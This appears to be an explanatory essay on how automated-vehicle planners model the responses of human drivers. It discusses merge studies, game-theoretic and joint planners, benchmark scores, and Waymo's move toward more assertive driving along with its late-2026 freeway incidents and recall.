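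*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) more directly tests planning around another driver's response. In the study, 20 drivers took part in a virtual-reality merge with a version of the planner by Sadigh and colleagues that had retuned reward weights. The drivers believed another participant was always driving the other car, but in half the trials it was automated.

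The planner did almost as well as a person by the usual measures. Collisions happened in 3 percent of trials with the planner and 1 percent of trials between people, which wasn't a significant difference. But drivers spent significantly longer watching the automated car, and felt safe less often after the merge. Thirteen of the 20 drivers noticed that cars of certain colors drove differently, and one wrote that the green car, which was automated, "didn't know what he wanted to do".

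These drivers also changed how they drove. Five said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get in front, and seven became more careful. A planner that expects drivers to give way would be dangerously wrong about the first group. The second group's caution would reward the planner for behavior they disliked. The size of these effects on a real road is uncertain because the headsets showed no rear-view mirrors and most participants came from one technical university.

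*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a merging planner that weighs both cars' payoffs. In 100 simulated merges, it had no collisions, and the front car on the main road ended up at 9.12 meters per second, compared with 7.88 to 8.75 with three other planners. There was also less jerky movement. The study infers social acceptance from these simulated measures without asking any drivers, so it can miss how drivers would feel about the merges.

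### Drivers who take advantage

A car that is known to give way encourages people to go first. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) looked for this effect in recordings made by Waymo's automated cars. They compared 706 cases of a human driver cutting in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 cases of one cutting in front of another human driver.

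| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

The difference in median gap remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared cars at similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 meters). Drivers may be exploiting a car they expect to brake, or they may have correctly judged that a smaller gap is safe in front of it. The recordings are consistent with both explanations. The researchers interpret the higher speed of the cars cutting in as a sign of exploitation, but a car that is faster than the one behind it is pulling away, which makes a short gap less dangerous. The shortest gaps were also rarer in front of the Waymo car.

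Experiments with money give clearer evidence of exploitation. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, used a game in which one player can trust the other, who then chooses either 70 points for each player or 100 points for themselves and none for their partner. In the United States, 75 percent of people returned a human's trust, but only 34 percent returned an AI agent's. In Japan the figures were 66 and 56 percent, and the difference was not significant. People in Japan also felt guiltier about exploiting the AI agent than people in the United States did (2.5 against 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6).

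These were single anonymous games for small sums, the AI agent carried no passenger, and there was no risk of a crash. But they suggest that a model of human behavior fitted in one country could wrongly predict how people in another would treat a courteous robot car.

Even a patient driver has a reason to hold speed if the robot car might give up on merging. A planner that learns the driver's type adds to that incentive, because it can classify a patient driver who holds speed early on as hurried. As a result, the planner's estimates are less reliable and the robot car misses merges it could have made.

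### What the reward counts

The claim that a better human model improves the robot's own result therefore needs a definition of that result. Compare a planner that knows the patient driver will ease off with a moving-obstacle planner that drops behind and earns 4:

| Courtesy weight $\lambda_c$ | Value of merging | What the car does | Gain from the better model | Patient driver gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
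| 0 | 10 | merges | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | merges | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | drops behind | 0 | 8 |

The human model is equally accurate in every row, but the gain from getting the human to give something up shrinks. The gain from avoiding a failed merge remains at every weight, because both drivers lose when the hurried driver doesn't slow down for a merging car.

Courtesy also makes the planner depend more on the fitted reward $R_H$, which it now uses to measure harm as well as to predict behavior. Under the noisily rational rule, recorded choices determine only the product $\beta R_H$. If an engineer assumes the same $\beta$ for everyone, a driver who shares the patient driver's preferences but chooses twice as randomly will seem to have rewards half as large, and their loss from the merge will appear to be 1 instead of 2. With $\lambda_c = 4$, the planner values merging at 6 and goes ahead, although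 it would have given way to the more consistent driver. Driving data alone can't correct this, so someone has to decide how to compare one driver's inconvenience with another's.

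## What do present driving systems assume about other drivers?

Most driving planners still make the moving-obstacle assumption: they predict where other cars will go and then plan around those predictions. Newer research planners let the predictions depend on the car's own plan, and some bring back part of the shared-goal assumption. News reports on robotaxis describe how the cars behave in traffic, but not how their planners model other drivers.

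### Predict first, plan second

In the older design, a car's software detects what is around it, predicts where each road user will go, plans a path and steers along it. The planner receives the predictions as fixed paths, which Huang and colleagues call "immutable objects".

In most existing systems, the human in effect moves first and the car adapts, according to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025). *Driving is a Game* calls this design "human leader". *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that the design relies on the car giving priority to everyone else, which makes the car too cautious.

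Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) note in *INTERACT* that the strongest planners on the nuPlan benchmark that reason about other cars still assume that each one keeps its current speed and heading. A car could instead plan before predicting how others will respond, but Distelzweig and colleagues object that influence still runs in only one direction, from the car to the other drivers.

### Predicting a reaction to each plan

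A conditioned predictor takes one of the car's possible plans as input and forecasts what everyone else would do if the car followed it. It serves the same purpose as the best response $u_H^*(u_R)$, but it is a network trained on recorded traffic, so nobody has to write down the human's reward.

Running a large network for every plan the car might consider takes too long, so Distelzweig and colleagues run theirs for only five plans at each step. Each plan represents a different intention, such as an early lane change or staying in the lane at a lower speed. The network predicts everyone's movements in half-second pieces. The planner replaces the pieces predicted for its own car with those from the plan, so the other cars' later movements respond to that plan. It then improves each of the five plans by testing small variations, 24 at a time for ten rounds, without running the network again.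 Reusing the predictions this way assumes that drivers react mainly to a car's apparent intention, and much less to its exact path.

The forecast is reliable only near the plan that produced it, so the planner penalizes variations that stray too far from that plan. Without this penalty, the car made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points on a set of difficult scenes and by 6.7 points on lane changes. The planner had apparently found paths that looked safe because the predicted drivers were still reacting to a different plan.

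The researchers also swapped the forecasts and left the rest of the planner alone. Driving scores are out of 100.

| Forecast of other cars | Difficult scenes of many kinds | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, conditioned on the car's plan | 85.35 | 89.07 |
| Learned, not conditioned | 85.49 | 84.71 |
| Constant speed | 84.11 | 85.28 |

Conditioning the forecast made almost no difference on the mixed scenes. On lane changes, it scored more than four points higher than the unconditioned forecast, entirely because the car made faster progress. This fits the merging example, where modeling the car's influence helps only with drivers who make room because the car moves over. However, there were only 30 lane-change scenes, and the other cars used a simple car-following rule.

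Conditioned predictions can also be too optimistic. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they lead to more aggressive driving than unconditioned ones. One possible reason is that human drivers choose when to merge. Suppose that 30 percent of drivers make room, whatever the merging car does. People can often tell which drivers these are, so they merge ahead of 90 percent of the drivers who make room and only 10 percent of the others. Among recorded merges, the share in which the other driver made room is then

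$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.79.$$

A predictor trained on these recordings learns that a merging car usually finds room. If a robot car can't read the signs the human drivers used and merges anyway, it finds room only 30 percent of the time. The predictor also receives the other driver's recent movements, which should reduce this error but may not eliminate it.

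### Planning the neighbors' paths as well

Chen, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, replace the conditioned predictor with a joint plan. Their planner, from the research group of the chip company Nvidia, starts with a learned network that predicts the neighbors' paths $\hat{u}_H$ without knowing what the car will do. It then optimizes the car's path together with the paths of six nearby road users, while up to ten others stay on their predicted paths. The neighbors' half of the solution becomes the prediction of how they will react. In simplified form, the planner solves

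$$\min_{u_R,\,u_H}\; \eta_R\big[J_{\text{route}}(u_R) + J_{\text{smooth}}(u_R)\big] + \eta_H\big[J_{\text{dev}}(u_H, \hat{u}_H) + J_{\text{smooth}}(u_H)\big],$$

and the paths must avoid collisions and stay on the road. $J_{\text{route}}$ is the cost of leaving the car's intended route and speed, $J_{\text{dev}}$ is the cost of moving the neighbors off their predicted paths, and $J_{\text{smooth}}$ penalizes hard or jerky acceleration. The weights $\eta_R$ and $\eta_H$ set how much the car's costs and the neighbors' costs count.

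This has the form of the shared-goal assumption, because a single objective covers everybody and the planner chooses the neighbors' actions along with its own. Chen and colleagues call it "obviously naive" to assume unlimited control over other drivers, so they add the two penalties in the second bracket, which they describe as penalizing the car for forcing a neighbor off its expected path. The neighbors must also obey physical limits on speed, acceleration and turning.

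A made-up merge shows how much the penalties hold the neighbors back. The robot car wants to merge ahead of the human, but if both cars kept to their preferred paths, they would end up 8 meters too close. The robot car can speed up to gain $x$ meters and the human can drop back $y$ meters, with $x + y = 8$. If the cost is $\eta_R x^2 + \eta_H y^2$, the cheapest joint plan has the human drop back

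$$y = 8\,\frac{\eta_R}{\eta_R + \eta_H}.$$

| $\eta_R / \eta_H$ | Robot car gains | Planner expects the human to drop back |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 6 m | 2 m |
| 1 | 4 m | 4 m |
| 3 | 2 m | 6 m |

When $\eta_H$ is very large, the neighbors stay on their predicted paths, as under the moving-obstacle assumption. When $\eta_H$ is close to zero, they do whatever suits the robot car, as under the shared-goal assumption.

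Chen and colleagues describe the two weights as a way to set how selfish or altruistic the car is, with a larger $\eta_R$ making it more selfish. But the weights also affect how the planner predicts the human will react. If an engineer raises the ratio from 1 to 3 to make the car more assertive, the planner also predicts that the human will drop back 6 meters instead of 4, although nothing about the human has changed. If the human drops back only 2 meters, the cars end up 4 meters closer than predicted. In the best-response model, the engineer can fit the human's reaction to recorded driving and set the car's reward separately.

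The researchers tuned these weights by hand. They acknowledge that nothing in the training makes the neighbors' planned paths match how real drivers would respond. Learning those responses would require data on how the same driver would have reacted to a different move, which generally doesn't exist.

The method is also optimistic about which future will occur. Like Sadigh's planner, it searches only near its starting guess, so it tries up to six guesses that differ in how the car moves around its neighbors, such as staying behind one or passing on its left, and keeps the lowest-cost solution. The learned network predicts several possible futures for the neighbors and gives each a probability, but the planner ignores the probabilities because Chen and colleagues found them unreliable. It can therefore choose an unlikely future in which a neighbor leaves room over a likely one in which the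 neighbor doesn't. The penalties limit how far a neighbor strays from a predicted path, but they don't stop the planner from picking the most convenient prediction. The optimistic variant of FF-Replan chose among outcomes in much the same way.

### How the joint planner drove

Chen and colleagues compared their planner with two others in 50 simulated scenes from Boston. One treated the same predictions as fixed paths and optimized only the car's own path. The other used a conditioned predictor to pick the best of a set of sampled plans.

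| Planner | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the road | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimization | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Fixed predictions | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Sampled plans, conditioned prediction | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The planner with fixed predictions made the most progress but had by far the most collisions, even though such planners have a reputation for caution. Chen and colleagues suspect that when several cars are close by, the predicted paths sometimes leave no safe plan, and the planner then overreacts, especially to bad predictions. Trautman's robot had similar trouble in the cafeteria. In this test, even a rough, hand-tuned model of how nearby drivers react worked much better than having no such model.

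The lead over the conditioned predictor is harder to interpret, because the two planners also search for paths differently. Chen and colleagues credit their result mainly to the search over passing orders and the finer detail of the optimized paths. Conditioning helped the sampling planner, whose overall score fell from 0.71 to 0.64 without it.

They also looked at the few collisions that the simulator attributed to their planner and concluded that the neighboring cars were at fault, because those cars had failed to yield while turning right or changing lanes. They may be right about fault, but a planner that assumes its neighbors will avoid it is likely to have trouble when one doesn't yield.

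Joint optimization cut prediction time from 0.69 seconds to 0.05. Setting up the optimization took another 0.15 seconds, and solving it took 0.15 seconds for each starting guess. Solving from six guesses one after another would use up the time saved, so joint optimization is faster only if they are solved in parallel, which Chen and colleagues list as a future improvement.

### Games in current planners

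*Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) surveys planners for highways, merges, roundabouts, intersections without signals, and racing. It separates cooperative games, in which vehicles coordinate to improve a shared result, from non-cooperative games, in which each vehicle pursues its own. Automated cars that communicate can share an objective because their engineers can give them one, but a planner that uses a joint objective with a human driver assumes that the driver shares it, which may be false.

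The survey's methods for merging among human drivers make different assumptions about those drivers. Some treat the merging car as the leader in a Stackelberg game, and Lin and Tian warn that this approach needs a reliable model of how the follower responds. Others compute a Nash equilibrium, which may leave out courtesy unless an engineer adds it to the rewards. A third group estimates how aggressive each driver is or allows for errors in the drivers' choices.

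The survey also describes a study that compared three kinds of game for automated cars at a roundabout. Individual cars met their own objectives better in the leader-follower game than in the Nash equilibrium, because a fixed order of moves avoided standoffs. The cooperative game was the most efficient overall but could override individual preferences. All the cars were automated, so no human had to accept the role of follower.

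*Driving is a Game* combines a game with learned predictions. A network proposes five possible paths for each neighbor, and the planner proposes 128 for its own car. In each of ten rounds, every car shifts weight toward the paths that do best for it, given the current weights on everyone else's. The weight $w$ on a path with reward $R$ changes from round $k$ to the next by

$$w^{k+1} = w^k e^{cR}.$$

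Each neighbor has its own goal, which combines progress, comfort and distance from other cars. The confidence $c$, between 0 and 1, is the planner's estimate of the probability that the game explains this neighbor's recent movements better than the original prediction did. It works much like the rationality coefficient $\beta$. Suppose easing off and holding speed are equally likely at first, and easing off is worth 2 more to the neighbor. After one round, the planner estimates an 88 percent chance that the neighbor eases off if $c = 1$, but only 55 percent if $c = 0.1$. If a neighbor repeatedly moves in ways the game didn't predict, the planner goes back to treating it as a moving obstacle.

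The test compared the game-based planner with one that chose from the same kind of proposals but assumed constant speeds. The simulated traffic was controlled by models trained on human driving. The game-based planner scored higher on lane changes (70.03 versus 63.40) but lower on a random sample of scenes (86.50 versus 89.50). Modeling other drivers' goals seems worthwhile mainly when the car needs their cooperation, although the lane-change result again comes from only 30 scenes.

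### Learning to predict and plan together

Another approach trains one network to output the car's plan and other road users' movements together. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) says this approach is increasingly popular because the network can learn humanlike driving directly from demonstrations, but warns that recordings of complex interactions are still scarce. *HYPE* (2025) argues that such networks overlook how the car and nearby road users influence each other.

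Distelzweig and colleagues write that joint prediction and planning assumes all vehicles follow a joint driving objective. That describes the Nvidia planner well, but it fits a network that imitates recorded traffic less well, because the recordings include drivers who refused to make room. Still, if the network outputs a single combined future, the car's part of it is safe only if the other drivers act as predicted, as in any joint plan.

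*Driving is a Game* reports that two planners of this kind, GameFormer and DiffusionPlanner, scored 37.98 and 29.78 in the lane-change test with learned traffic. The rule-based planner from Dauner and colleagues scored 54.06, even though it can't change lanes. The low scores may come mainly from the training data rather than the shared objective. Ordinary driving is mostly lane keeping, so a network trained to imitate it has few contested lane changes to learn from.

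Self-play avoids the shortage of recordings. TerraZero, a planner trained this way, scored 94.19 on a standard set of mostly routine scenes, slightly above the 93.18 of the planner with five conditioned plans. On a large set of unusual scenes, TerraZero scored 71.31 and the other planner scored 79.11, according to Distelzweig and colleagues. A self-play planner has no explicit model of other drivers, and its assumptions about them come from its training partners, as with the self-play cooks in Overcooked.

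### Robotaxis become more assertive

Waymo's robotaxis used to yield very readily to other drivers. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that they let the other driver go first when both reached a stop sign at the same time. One regular passenger sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

By late 2025, Waymo's cars had become more assertive. Bindley describes one at a four-way stop with several lanes setting off with the car beside it to avoid waiting its turn. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which it needed to do to expand in San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. In an interview quoted by SFist (2025), David Margines, another Waymo director, argued that assertive cars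 are more predictable because they do what people expect other drivers to do. Waymo also reports that its cars have 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers.

These statements describe how Waymo wants its cars to behave, but not the planner or its human model. An observer couldn't tell from a change in a car's behavior which part of the software had changed, because several different changes could have the same effect. With the rewards in the first table, if the planner estimates a 70 percent chance that the human will ease off, merging is worth 1 on average. That is less than dropping behind is worth, so the car drops behind. If a new human model raises the estimate to 85 percent, merging is worth 5.5 and the car merges. If engineers instead keep the old model and reduce the penalty for a failed merge from 20 to 8, merging is worth 4.6 and the car also merges.

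Some of the new behavior may not involve a human model. Ludwick's example was that Waymo cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. That could just be a change in how the car weighs two traffic rules.

### Blocked streets and closed freeways

Waymo's cars still get stuck. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two of them at an intersection. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, November 2026) describes a video of 23 Waymo cars lined up behind a van in San Francisco, apparently because they wouldn't cross a double solid line to pass it. These are single incidents, and neither shows that the cars misjudged another driver. A parked van doesn't react to anyone, so even the best model of its driver wouldn't have helped.

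The most serious recent problems happened on freeways. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Starting November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States. It had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The regulator's stated concern was cars entering closed roads, which has little to do with predicting other drivers.

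A second incident had more to do with other people's intentions. On November 6, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while a crew cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video in which a Waymo car edged toward an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car fell back in line.

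This looks a lot like the merging example, in which the car edges over to test whether a driver will make room. A planner that accurately modeled the officers' goals would have predicted that they would close any gap. But the car may just as well have failed to recognize the patrol cars as a roadblock and treated them as slow traffic with free space beside it. The video is consistent with both explanations, and deciding between them would require the car's records of what it detected and predicted.

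Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update on November 20. The recall covers closed freeway lanes and intersections where someone directs traffic by hand, Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Hogan argues that both problems come from the social side of driving, in which people wave each other through and improvise an order when the usual rules stop applying. But an officer's wave is an instruction, which a car has to recognize and obey even if it forecasts every other driver perfectly.
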